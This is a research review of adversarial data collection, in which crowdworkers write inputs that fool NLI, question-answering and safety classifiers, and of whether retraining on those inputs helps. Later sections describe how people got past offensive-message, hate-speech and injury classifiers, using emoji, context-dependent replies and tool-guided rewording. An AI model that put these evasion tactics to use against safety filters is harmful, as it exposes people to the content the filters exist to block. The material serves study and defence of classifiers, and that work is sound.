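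The ordinary questions serve as a control. Adding them lowered the score on four datasets but raised the average to 47.7. They lowered the score on the relations dataset by 3.5 points, compared with 13.1 for the fooling questions, so most of the larger drop came from the kind of question and not just from retraining. This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that training on human attacks can cause new failures. Some caution is needed because the paper doesn't report run-to-run variation for the model trained on all the original data, though the largest drops are several times the variation between runs of the retrained models.

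RoBERTa's score on held-out questions from the original data fell only slightly, from 73.5 to 72.6 after training on the fooling questions and to 73.0 after training on the ordinary ones. This is the usual check, and on its own it would not have revealed the double-digit losses elsewhere.

In the ELECTRA experiment, however, adding questions that had fooled ELECTRA raised RoBERTa's average score on outside datasets from 46.6 to 48.3, with lower scores on only five datasets. Adding ordinary questions instead raised the average to 49.9. Fooling questions therefore led to a lower average than ordinary questions in both experiments, but reduced it below its starting point in only one. The two sets of fooling questions differ in size, passages and writers, and the results don't show which of these differences mattered.

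In the BERT experiment, adding the random draw to the original data raised the outside average to 47.0, nearly five points above the result with fooling questions, and worked almost as well on the adversarial tests. At most about a third of the questions in the draw had failed to fool BERT, yet using them in place of fooling questions was enough to remove the average loss. Either these easier questions helped RoBERTa keep its ability to answer ordinary ones, or the draw contained a smaller share of mistaken and peculiar questions. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model might matter more than succeeding.

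### A smaller experiment with the opposite result

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) also assigned question writers at random, but found that models trained on adversarial data did better on the same 12 outside datasets. Each group supplied 2,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and three other workers checked every question. The model in the loop was an ELECTRA made much harder to fool by earlier training on SQuAD, the questions from Beat the AI and a large set of machine-written adversarial questions.

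Writers earned a bonus for fooling this model but could also submit questions that it answered correctly, and nearly all their questions were ones it got right. Its verified error rate was 1.86% on their questions, compared with 0.63% on questions from people who weren't trying to fool it. A training set of 2,000 "adversarial" questions therefore contained only about 40 confirmed failures, and it differed from the ordinary set mostly in that its writers had tried to fool the model.

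The researchers trained new copies of ELECTRA on each set and scored them by word overlap. The models trained on the adversarial set averaged 58.8 across the 12 outside datasets, compared with 52.0 for those trained on the ordinary set, and scored higher on every dataset. The margins ranged from 0.1 points on SQuAD to 20.1 on the trivia questions with search results. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to both sets raised the averages to 60.1 and 56.1, narrowing the gap to four points.

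The closest equivalent in the larger study is the random draw, since neither set required questions to fool the model. Training on the random draw alone scored 1.3 exact-match points below ordinary data on average, whereas here the adversarial set scored 6.8 points higher on word overlap. These results disagree, but by less than a comparison with the fooling set would suggest. Bartolo and colleagues trained on far fewer questions and noted that adversarial data tends to help more when data is scarce. They also did not report variation between runs, which can be large with so little training data.

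The rest of the experiment supports the idea that fooling the model isn't what makes the data useful. In other groups, a second model suggested questions that writers could accept, edit or reject. When the suggestions were chosen to be hard, the verified error rate rose as high as 9.5%, about five times the rate without help. But models trained on that data averaged 55.5 on the outside datasets, below the 58.8 for models trained on questions from unaided adversarial writers. This isn't a clean test, because the suggestions changed the questions in other ways too, but if the failures themselves were what helped, a fivefold increase in confirmed failures should have raised scores.

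### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Both question-answering experiments stopped after one round. Wallace and colleagues suspected this was too early, because writers facing an improving model have to keep inventing new kinds of examples and may eventually cover most of what the task requires. To make many rounds practical, they limited NLI to ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects ranging from yellow fever experiments to a crooked baseball owner. The only decision was whether a hypothesis definitely followed from the paragraph.

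The ordinary group wrote without a model. The fixed-model group faced a RoBERTa model that never changed, and the updated-model group faced a copy that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, 550 in each of 20 rounds. The strict agreement rule left 7,684 from the ordinary group, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the updated-model group. Nobody could join more than one group, and the groups worked in parallel at the same time of day.

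Hypotheses from the last round show how writing against a model changed what people wrote. One paragraph says that the scientist Michael Faraday's father married Margaret Hastwell and was the third of ten children. A writer working without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A writer working against the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine aunts and uncles, which is also true, but the model got it wrong.

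For the main test, three of the researchers wrote 680 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, and five other specialists wrote 320. They worked without a model but tried to make the hypotheses challenging and cover many kinds of reasoning. Fifteen crowdworkers labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers dropped the 21 for which fewer than ten workers chose the intended label.

After each round, Wallace and colleagues trained new models on each group's accumulated data. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its gains levelled off while the adversarial groups kept improving. After 20 rounds, the updated-model group's best model answered 84.4% of the test correctly. It made 26% fewer errors than the ordinary group's best model, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The fixed-model group scored in between, and all three differences were statistically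 significant. The updated-model group used about a tenth fewer training examples than the ordinary group, although each cost roughly twice as much to collect. The updated-model group's best model was still clearly less accurate than people.

The fresh attacks support the same conclusion, since the writers' success rate fell only against the updated model. Their hypotheses grew more complex over the same period, so they hadn't simply stopped trying. Retraining left fewer failures that people could find, at least on these ten paragraphs.

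### What changed in the examples

Wallace and colleagues cut the three training sets to the same size, 6,911 hypotheses, and measured how varied and how predictable they were. Similarity is the average overlap between a hypothesis and its closest match in the same set, so a lower score means a more varied set. The last row gives the accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis, not the paragraph.

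| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to closest match | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy without the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The updated-model group wrote longer, harder and somewhat more varied hypotheses. The differences in vocabulary were small, less than 10% for single words. The group's sentence structure became steadily more complex over the rounds, while the other two groups' stayed about the same. This fits the idea that an improving model leads writers to keep trying new kinds of hypotheses, though it doesn't prove that variety caused the better test scores.

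Accuracy without the paragraph was lower for the adversarial sets than for the ordinary one, which suggests fewer accidental hints in the wording, but part of the drop comes from a more even mix of labels. In the ordinary group, 58.5% of hypotheses had the same label, so always guessing that label would score about 58.5%. The figure was 56.3% for the fixed-model group and 54.6% for the updated-model group. The model without the paragraph beat this baseline by about 17 points with ordinary data, 13 with fixed-model data and 15 with updated-model data. The adversarial sets had modestly fewer hints, and retraining the model between rounds didn't reduce them further.

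Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the data helped only the kind of model that writers had attacked. They trained ALBERT, a different language model that no writer had faced, on each complete set. Its accuracy on the expert test rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with fixed-model data and 85.8% with updated-model data. The order is the same as for RoBERTa, so the advantage isn't limited to one model, but the gap between ordinary and updated-model data was smaller, at 2.7 points compared with about 5.5 for RoBERTa.

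Most of ALBERT's improvement on the ten paragraphs came from training on many examples about them. It gained 14 points from several thousand ordinary hypotheses about these paragraphs, and less than three more when the writers were trying to fool a constantly improving model.

The advantage didn't carry over to other material. The researchers tested the final models on part of MultiNLI and on HANS, a set of examples used to detect whether a model assumes that shared words mean entailment. On both, the models from all three groups had accuracy comparable to that of the RoBERTa model they started from. Training on thousands of examples about ten paragraphs caused no visible new failures on these tests, but 20 rounds of attack didn't make the model better at NLI in general either.

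### Whether the experiments conflict

Adversarial data usually did worse than ordinary data in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, but it did better in the one by Wallace and colleagues, who expected the number of rounds to explain the difference. Their early results seem to support this. Ordinary data did better for the first four rounds, so an experiment that stopped there would have reached much the same conclusion as Kaushik and colleagues.

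The fixed-model group makes that explanation less convincing. Its writers attacked the same model throughout, so its 20 rounds amount to one very long round, yet its data still overtook ordinary data. Updating the model added a further gain, but the reversal didn't depend on it. The later rounds gave both groups more examples about the same passages.

The experiments differ greatly in how many examples they collected per passage. Four rounds on ten paragraphs produced about 220 hypotheses per paragraph before checking, and 20 rounds left around 700 per paragraph after checking. The question-answering study had about three questions per passage. It used more training examples overall, so the amount of data can't explain its less favourable result. A plausible explanation is that ordinary writers eventually run out of new things to say about a paragraph. After several hundred ordinary hypotheses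 about Faraday's family, most new ones repeat earlier ones, while trying to fool a model gives people a reason to look further. With three questions per passage, ordinary writers are far from running out.

The choice of test matters at least as much. The expert test covers the same ten paragraphs as the training data, and its writers deliberately spread it across difficult kinds of reasoning. This makes it closer to an adversarial test than to a random sample of ordinary inputs, even though nobody used a model to write it. The 12 outside datasets use new passages and different styles of question. Wallace and colleagues found no advantage for adversarial data when they tested their models on new passages, so their results hardly conflict with those from question answering. Adversarial data helped with demanding questions about familiar passages and with questions that people had written to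 fool a model, and neither study found a general benefit beyond that.

The 2,000-question experiment still conflicts with the other results, because its benefit did extend to new passages. Its writers, like those in the ten-passage study, could keep examples that the model had answered correctly, and other people had checked every example. The worst results came from the fooling sets, which kept only examples that fooled the model and left most of them unchecked. Selection and mislabelling could plausibly have caused much of that harm, but no experiment has varied them separately while holding everything else constant.

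For now, a mixed training set is the safer choice. Kiela and colleagues recommended one because people attacking a model produce a different range of inputs from people who aren't. The results above mostly support them, though the questions that fooled BERT still hurt performance when mixed with twice as many original ones.

Nobody appears to have repeated these comparisons with human writers and a current language model. The closest recent parallel is *PeerReveal* (2026), which describes a system for detecting peer reviews written or reworded by AI. The detector's second stage of training uses text from a generator that has learned to evade it. As a control, the researchers replaced this with the same amount of text from the generator before it had learned to evade the detector. This ordinary text raised the detector's average score over three classes of review from 71.0 to 72.4, while the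 adversarial text raised it to 81.2.

The adversarial text therefore improved results by nearly nine points more than the same amount of ordinary text. But a machine wrote all the additional text, and it could produce far more of whatever worked than a crowdworker can. The result shows that the amount of data can't always explain the gain from adversarial training. It doesn't show whether people's attacks on a current model would help more than the same amount of ordinary writing.

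### Ambiguous inputs

The experiments so far count a model's answers as right or wrong. Some inputs have no single right answer because careful readers disagree about them. Training on human attacks could affect how a model treats these inputs, and Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, identified two ways this could happen, with opposite effects.

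The search for failures may collect too many ambiguous inputs. Let p(y) be the share of people who choose label y for some input, and q(y) the probability that the model gives to that label. The model's average loss on the input, when the labels come from randomly chosen people, splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) is the entropy of the human answers. It is zero when everyone agrees and largest when they split evenly, and training the model can't reduce it. KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human shares, and it is zero when they match. For a perfect model the KL term is zero everywhere, so the inputs with the highest loss are the ones that divide people most. As a model approaches that point, people looking for its failures should find more cases where the right answer is arguable. That may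 be partly why checkers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent failures in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI.

The checking step has the opposite effect, because requiring agreement removes most of the arguable cases. A model trained on the remaining examples may rarely see an input it should be unsure about, and may learn to be confident about everything.

Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this, as an invented example shows. Suppose 55 of 100 people say that a passage entails a hypothesis, 40 say it leaves the matter open and five say it contradicts the hypothesis. One model gives these labels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 98%, 1% and 1%. Both choose the most popular label, so they are equally accurate. But with natural logarithms, the KL term is about 0.03 for the first model and 1.24 for the second, which gives a probability of only 1% to the label that 40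 people chose.

Li and Michael trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI and MultiNLI, another on Adversarial NLI alone, and a third on all three datasets. They tested the models on about 3,100 SNLI and MultiNLI examples that an earlier project had given 100 human labels each. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the models at any level of human agreement.

The model trained only on adversarial data was nearly certain about many more examples than the other two models were, and its uncertainty rose less as human disagreement rose. Its probabilities were also much further from the shares of people who chose each label, especially on the examples that divided people most. When it was more than 80% confident on SNLI examples, it was right significantly less often than its confidence implied, and the same result was borderline on MultiNLI. The model trained on all the data behaved much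 like the one trained on ordinary data. All three models were overconfident to some extent.

This may be a new failure, and an unusual one. Counting negative flips would miss it, because they record only changes in the model's chosen answer, and here the answers were about as good as before. It could still matter to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which cases a person should review. A detector that is certain about everything sends nothing for review, not even the cases on which reviewers would disagree.

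The experiment doesn't establish that the adversarial method is responsible. The test examples come from SNLI and MultiNLI, so of the three models, only the one trained solely on Adversarial NLI was tested on unfamiliar kinds of text. Li and Michael raised this objection and replied that unfamiliar text should have hurt accuracy as well. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, since a model can be badly calibrated on new material and still choose the right label. The Adversarial NLI training set was also less than a fifth the size of the ordinary one.

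Even if the method is responsible, the agreement rule might not be the cause. Writers who can earn a bonus may prefer clear model mistakes over arguable ones, which would make their examples unambiguous before anyone checked them. Training a model on the unfiltered examples would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

The result is mostly reassuring for developers who mix ordinary examples into their training data. But ordinary examples made up about 85% of the mixture, and Li and Michael did not establish how far that share could fall before the extra overconfidence returned.

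## Safety classifiers trained on human attacks

A safety classifier reads text and flags it if it is harmful. Websites use such classifiers to find abuse, and developers use them to block harmful output from language models. A single missed message can hurt somebody, and people whose messages get blocked have a reason to keep trying. If a classifier misses one harmful message in 1,000, someone who sends 1,000 different ones will get one through on average.

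Developers could reduce the misses by flagging anything doubtful, but false alarms do harm too. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) found that a popular commercial classifier wrongly flagged 84% of statements that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. To judge whether training on attacks has repaired a safety classifier, we need to know both what it misses and what it wrongly flags.

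### Offensive messages

Dinan and colleagues started with a BERT detector trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers for messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online, but that the detector would classify as safe. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. From the second round on, a message earned a point only if both the original detector and the latest retrained one classified it as safe. Each round supplied 1,000 offensive messages, and the researchers added nine safe messages from ordinary small talk for each one.

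Both detectors judged every message, so we can compare them on the same attacks. The last column covers a later round in which workers continued an existing conversation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average points out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| Messages the original detector missed | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 94.5% |
| Messages the latest detector missed | 74.3% | 31.7% | 19.1% | 78.2% |

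The original detector did no better in rounds 2 and 3 than in round 1, so the workers had not become worse at writing attacks. The retrained detectors caught most of the messages that the original missed. Dinan and colleagues describe the collected messages as clearly offensive but don't mention having other people check each one, so these aren't verified error rates.

Nearly all the remaining misses were failures that the retraining had not covered. Only 0.6% of messages in round 2 and 0.8% in round 3 got past the retrained detector but not the original. But workers earned nothing for such messages, so they had no reason to look for them.

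In the conversation round, workers could write a reply that was harmless on its own but cruel as an answer to what came before. The detector received only the reply, so training on single messages could not have taught it to catch these cases. (The published figures for this round are inconsistent. If about 77% of messages got past both detectors, workers with two tries should have averaged about 4.7 points, not 2.89. Both figures still show that the attack was easier than in round 3.) The researchers then trained detectors on the whole conversation, and these did better on held-out messages from the same round, but the researchers did not test them against a new attack.

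Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who were not trying to fool a detector, and trained a separate detector on them. The table compares the two detectors after three rounds of data. The last row is calculated from the published precision and recall. Recall is the share of offensive messages that a detector catches.

| | Original detector | Plus ordinary data | Plus attacks |
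|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, round 1 attacks | 0% | 58% | 86% |
| Caught, round 2 attacks | 0% | 20% | 59% |
| Caught, round 3 attacks | 0% | 8% | 50% |
| Caught, ordinary offensive messages | 58% | 85% | 92% |
| Caught, offensive Wikipedia comments | 82% | 82% | 86% |
| False alarms per 100 offensive Wikipedia comments | 14 | 18 | 35 |

The original detector scores zero on the attacks by design, as BERT did in round 1 of Adversarial NLI. Training on ordinary data helped a lot against the first round of attacks but hardly at all against the third. The detector trained on attacks caught half of the third round, but it had the advantage of training on other messages from that round. In a fairer comparison, a detector trained only on 1,000 round 1 attacks caught 22% of the round 3 messages, while the detector trained on 3,000 ordinary messages caught 8%. Each round's test has only 100 offensive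 messages, so these percentages are rough.

Training on the attacks also led to the drop in precision on Wikipedia comments mentioned earlier. Training on ordinary data added far fewer false alarms, so most of the increase came from the attacks rather than from retraining itself. This is probably because the correct label for every attack was "offensive". Nobody wrote harmless messages that the detector would wrongly flag, so none of the failure examples taught it to flag less. Testing on fresh attacks could not reveal the added false alarms either, because workers only tried to get offensive messages past the detector.

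### Hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained a team of 20 people to write hateful statements that a detector would miss and harmless ones that it would flag. The first detector was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets, and 22% of those entries were hateful or toxic. The team then produced about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds, and the researchers retrained the detector after each round.

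The instructions changed between rounds. In round 1, writers used their own ideas. In round 2, they worked from a list of weaknesses known from earlier research, and in rounds 3 and 4, they took inspiration from real hateful websites. In every round after the first, half of the entries were copies of the other half, changed just enough to reverse the correct label.

The table shows how often the entries fooled the detector. The team did not record types of hate in round 1.

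| Share of entries that fooled the detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Not hateful | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| Hateful | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Threats | – | 18.4% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| Dehumanising language | – | 25.5% | 27.9% | 21.1% |
| Explicit insults and attacks | – | 28.7% | 29.2% | 26.9% |
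| Implicit hostility | – | 40.1% | 53.8% | 44.5% |
| Support for hateful groups or acts | – | 53.8% | 59.6% | 49.2% |

(The paper's text swaps the hateful and non-hateful figures for rounds 1 and 4, but its table fits the number of entries of each kind.)

The detector's overall error rate halved, but after round 2 the improvement came entirely from harmless entries. It misclassified hateful entries slightly more often in round 4 than in round 2. Over those rounds, its error rate fell by no more than five percentage points for any type of hate, and it rose for implicit hostility. The detector performed best on threats and worst on support for hateful groups, although round 4 included only 62 entries of the latter.

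The later training may still have helped with hateful content, because the writers were also getting better. Implicit hostility grew from 15% of the hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4. Other members of the team also disagreed more about the labels. Their agreement score for original entries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4. Experts settled the disputes, but some of the remaining errors probably concern statements on which reasonable people differ.

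The large fall after round 1 calls for similar caution. The reported average of 36.6% over all rounds is possible only if the rates include the altered copies, which people wrote without seeing the detector's response. Round 1 had no such copies, so it measured a more direct attack.

Running successive detectors on the same entries measures the gain better. Vidgen and colleagues scored each detector by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the hateful and harmless labels. About half of each test came from writers whose work was not in the training data. On the round 4 test, the starting detector scored 60.9, and training on round 1 data left that score unchanged. Adding round 2 data raised it to 74.8, and adding round 3 data to 76.0.

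Round 1 data did much more on its own test, raising the score from 44.8 to 90.2. The improvement from round 1 was therefore narrow, while the improvement from round 2 carried over to content the team wrote later under different instructions. The altered copies may have helped, since a detector can't classify both a statement and its near-identical opposite correctly by reacting to a few suspicious words. But round 2 also introduced the list of known weaknesses, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately.

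They also ran the detectors on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short statements divided into 29 tests. Each test covers one form of hate or one kind of harmless statement that resembles hate. Accuracy rose from 60% for the starting detector to 95% for the one trained on the first three rounds. In Röttger and colleagues' own experiments, the best classifier was a commercial one, which scored 77%.

Results after a single round were more mixed. The detector trained on round 1 data recognised 91% of the hateful statements but only 67% of the harmless ones, which was worse than before retraining. About 65% of the round 1 entries were hateful, and the researchers counted each entry five times in training, so the detector may have learned to flag more statements as hateful. The later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, and accuracy on harmless statements rose to 93%, repairing a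 new failure that the first round had apparently caused.

HateCheck was not a fully independent test, because Vidgen helped write it and the list given to writers in round 2 covered many of the same weaknesses. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 entries in their data that matched HateCheck statements except for capitalization and punctuation. That is far too few to explain the gain, but similar statements may have helped. A high score also shows only that a detector lacks the particular weaknesses HateCheck tests for, as Röttger and colleagues warned.

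In *Hatemoji*, the next attack, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked ten trained writers to fool a detector with statements containing emoji. The detector had learned from all four earlier rounds, but its training data contained few emoji. More than 60% of the writers' entries fooled it, a higher rate than in the first round. These entries exposed existing failures, since the detector had never been good at this kind of content. The detector was a DeBERTa model, which is newer than RoBERTa, so a weaker model does not explain the higher rate.

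One round of retraining with about 2,000 emoji examples cut the rate by 24 points, and the next round cut it by only one more. The F1 score on held-out emoji statements rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after the first retraining and then stayed level. Retraining barely affected the score on text-only statements, which went from 0.85 to 0.84. On a separate test, the retrained detector still flagged more than half of a set of neutral statements, such as a remark that the speaker's new manager is a woman.

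### Descriptions of injuries

In these projects, people could still fool the retrained classifiers within a few tries. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether training on attacks could make failures extremely rare (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). It chose a simple task in which a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, and a classifier rejects that sentence if it describes an injury.

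A failure was a new sentence that the classifier accepted even though it introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

The classifier was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, small by current standards. Its first training set contained 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote 1,492 examples while watching the classifier's score. GPT-3 produced 12,514 reworded versions of such examples, and contractors made another 4,904 with an editing tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested replacements. Some of these examples didn't fool the classifier or didn't describe an injury, but people labelled them all. The researchers removed an ordinary excerpt for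 every example they added, so a larger training set can't explain the results.

In the main test, contractors used the tool to attack four versions of the classifier over 14 days. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned every contractor a version without saying which it was, and other contractors checked the results. A smaller experiment measured attacks without the tool. The table compares the first and final classifiers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

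| | Before training on attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 accepted sentences | 3.0 (0–7.0) | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

Training roughly doubled the search time in both conditions. It had no visible effect on ordinary excerpts, whereas the training in Dinan and colleagues' study made performance on ordinary text worse. With only two misses before and two after, the experiment could not have detected even a halving of the miss rate. The first classifier was already very reliable on ordinary text, mainly because the researchers had set it to reject any sentence with an estimated chance of describing an injury above about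 0.2%. This threshold also made it reject a quarter of the harmless excerpts.

Ziegler and colleagues found that attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones. These attacks also tended to describe milder or less direct injuries. One researcher made that judgement by rating ten examples per classifier, without knowing which classifier each example had fooled.

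### What search time measures

Suppose each try takes an attacker t minutes and succeeds with probability p, independently of the other tries. The average time to find a failure is then t/p. If that average doubles while t stays the same, p has halved. But p depends on which inputs the attacker tries, so it is not the share of all possible inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

The time it takes to find a failure can be a poor guide to how many failures remain. Suppose contractors try only stories about fights, make one attempt per minute and succeed once in 13 attempts. Training halves their success rate, so finding a failure now takes an average of 26 minutes instead of 13. The classifier might also fail on ten stories about illness or on ten million, but the search time would be the same because nobody tried any. Training might also remove 99% of the failures but barely change the search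 time, because the few that remain are ones attackers think of immediately.

The emoji attack is a real case of the first kind. The share of entries that fooled the hate speech detector halved over four rounds of text attacks, but that drop did not predict how well the detector would handle emoji.

Search time does measure how much effort an attack takes for people with a given level of skill and a given tool. Doubling that effort may discourage a casual troublemaker, but it offers much less protection when many people attack at once or when one success is enough. A hundred people working separately at the contractors' pace would find a failure about every 16 seconds instead of every eight.

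The kind of failure attackers look for also matters. Redwood's contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged them to write borderline cases. After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tool to look for a worse failure. In about 40 minutes he had a sentence describing a sudden, gruesome death, to which the classifier assigned a 0.10% chance of injury. The average of 26 minutes is weak evidence of how hard such failures are to find, and a single example isn't enough to establish it.

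The researchers later acknowledged that they had fallen well short of their goal, which was a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. Training on attacks had not lowered the failure rate on random inputs or eliminated the worst failures, and they regretted that their first announcement had sounded too positive.

The researchers also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out examples made with the tool as harmless, although contractors had judged most of them to describe injuries. The longer search times therefore reflect changes in very low scores near the strict cutoff. The researchers suspected that much of the gain came from recognising signs that text had been edited with the tool. If so, the training made the classifier more likely to flag one style of attack, but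 not necessarily better at recognising injuries.

They did not think the project proved that the method fails. The classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks, and they had updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same few tactics. They thought that retraining after many small batches would have forced contractors to search more widely, and that rewarding contractors for the most serious failures would have given the classifier better examples.

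## Tests of whether a remaining failure is general or narrow

Success rates and search times measure how hard a failure is to find, but not what causes it. The failure might be an accident of one training run, a weakness of every model with the same design, or a gap in the training data. A repair may work across the whole blind spot or only for the wording and writers in the training set. Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time.

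| What the researchers change | Result if the failure or repair is general | Result if it is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | Retrained copies fail on the same inputs | Most copies get the inputs right |
| The architecture | Models of other designs fail too | Only the attacked design fails |
| A surface feature of the attack | The repaired model handles the altered attack | The errors return |
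| The training data, by adding a few examples of the failure | The model still fails, which points to a limit of the model | The failure closes, which points to a gap in the data |
| The attackers | Training on early attackers also helps against later ones | It helps only against the early ones |

### Another random seed

Two copies of a model trained on the same data disagree on some inputs, because some of their weights start at random and they see the examples in a different order. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF on their original data and tested the copies on the questions that had fooled the original models. The BERT copies answered 19.7% of these questions exactly right, the RoBERTa copies 15.7% and the BiDAF copies 10.7%. People matched the question writers' answers on about 60% of the same questions, so the copies reached between a sixth and a third of the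 human score.

To interpret these figures, let p be the probability that a newly trained copy answers a given question correctly. A question enters the collection only if the original copy got it wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. A new copy's expected accuracy on the collection is therefore

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

where E is the average over all the questions that writers tried. If p were 0.5 for every question, the failures would be pure accidents and a new copy would get half of them right. Now suppose p is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the other half. A copy still gets half of all questions right, but only 18% of the collected failures, and nine tenths of those failures come from the hard half.

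BERT is close to the second case. About 53% of the writers' attempts to fool it were unsuccessful, and its copies correctly answered 19.7% of the examples it got wrong, so most of its failures were persistent and a minority were accidents. The comparison is rough, because an attempt could be unsuccessful even when BERT's answer wasn't an exact match.

The same seems to be true of natural language inference. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested a BERT model trained on the same ordinary datasets as the model that writers attacked in round 1 of Adversarial NLI. It failed on 78% of the examples that had fooled the original model.

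A persistent failure could still come from the training data, the architecture or, for BERT and RoBERTa, the pretraining that all the copies share. Accidental failures are less informative because any retraining will remove some and create others, so people who attack a retrained model should find a few new failures even if the failure examples did no harm. Bartolo and colleagues suggested having writers face several copies at once, as in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI.

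### Another architecture

Nie and colleagues wrote that their writers had found weaknesses that apply to a whole "model class", which seems to conflict with their claim that the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all have different weaknesses.

The evidence for the first claim is that the attacked RoBERTa models scored only about 20% on rounds 2 and 3, well below the 33% expected from guessing. If the writers' examples had exploited the quirks of single copies, the other copies in the loop would have done better. But all the copies were RoBERTa models, so the result shows that the failures persist across random seeds, not whether they persist across architectures.

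To support the second claim, Nie and colleagues pointed out that BERT and XLNet outperformed the attacked RoBERTa models on rounds 2 and 3. That comparison was unfair because BERT and XLNet had trained on data from all three rounds, while each attacked RoBERTa model had seen no data from the round in which it was attacked. The table compares the three architectures after training on the same data.

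| Trained on all the data | Round 1 (fooled BERT) | Round 2 (fooled RoBERTa) | Round 3 (fooled RoBERTa) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the examples that had fooled BERT (round 1), but by less than one point on those that had fooled RoBERTa (rounds 2 and 3). XLNet was worse than RoBERTa on round 1 and slightly better on rounds 2 and 3. We would expect this if each architecture had some weaknesses of its own, although gaps of one to four points are small for tests of 1,000 to 1,200 examples.

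Most of what fooled RoBERTa appears to have been too hard for BERT as well, and a smaller part was specific to RoBERTa. After training on ordinary data and round 1, BERT did no better than guessing on round 2, although nobody in that round had tried to fool it. RoBERTa scored 13 points lower still, which is roughly the effect of being the target.

Beat the AI reports a similar but smaller crossover, in which each model scored lower than the other on the questions that had fooled it. When Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and all the adversarial questions, BERT scored 54.2 and RoBERTa 52.7 on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa. On the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 65.1 and BERT 62.2.

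Failures carry over more readily from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. When trained only on SQuAD, BiDAF scored 21.3 on the questions that had fooled BiDAF, while RoBERTa scored 64.3, not far below the human score of 78.5. RoBERTa avoided most of BiDAF's failures without training on any failure examples. BiDAF scored only 16.8 on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa. Whether a failure looks general therefore depends partly on which other model researchers test.

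Whether a failure looks general or narrow also depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a program to add distracting text to passages. One attack added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Another added ten words, usually gibberish, that the program repeatedly adjusted to lower one model's score. They compared four question-answering systems that normally scored between 71 and 80.

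Sentences aimed at one of these systems lowered its score to 27.3 and the scores of the other three to between 33 and 40. Word strings aimed at the same system lowered its score to 7.6 but left the others between 54 and 61. The sentences exploited a weakness all four systems shared, while much of the word strings' effect was specific to their target. Human writers make far fewer attempts than the program did, so they have less chance to tune an attack to one model's quirks.

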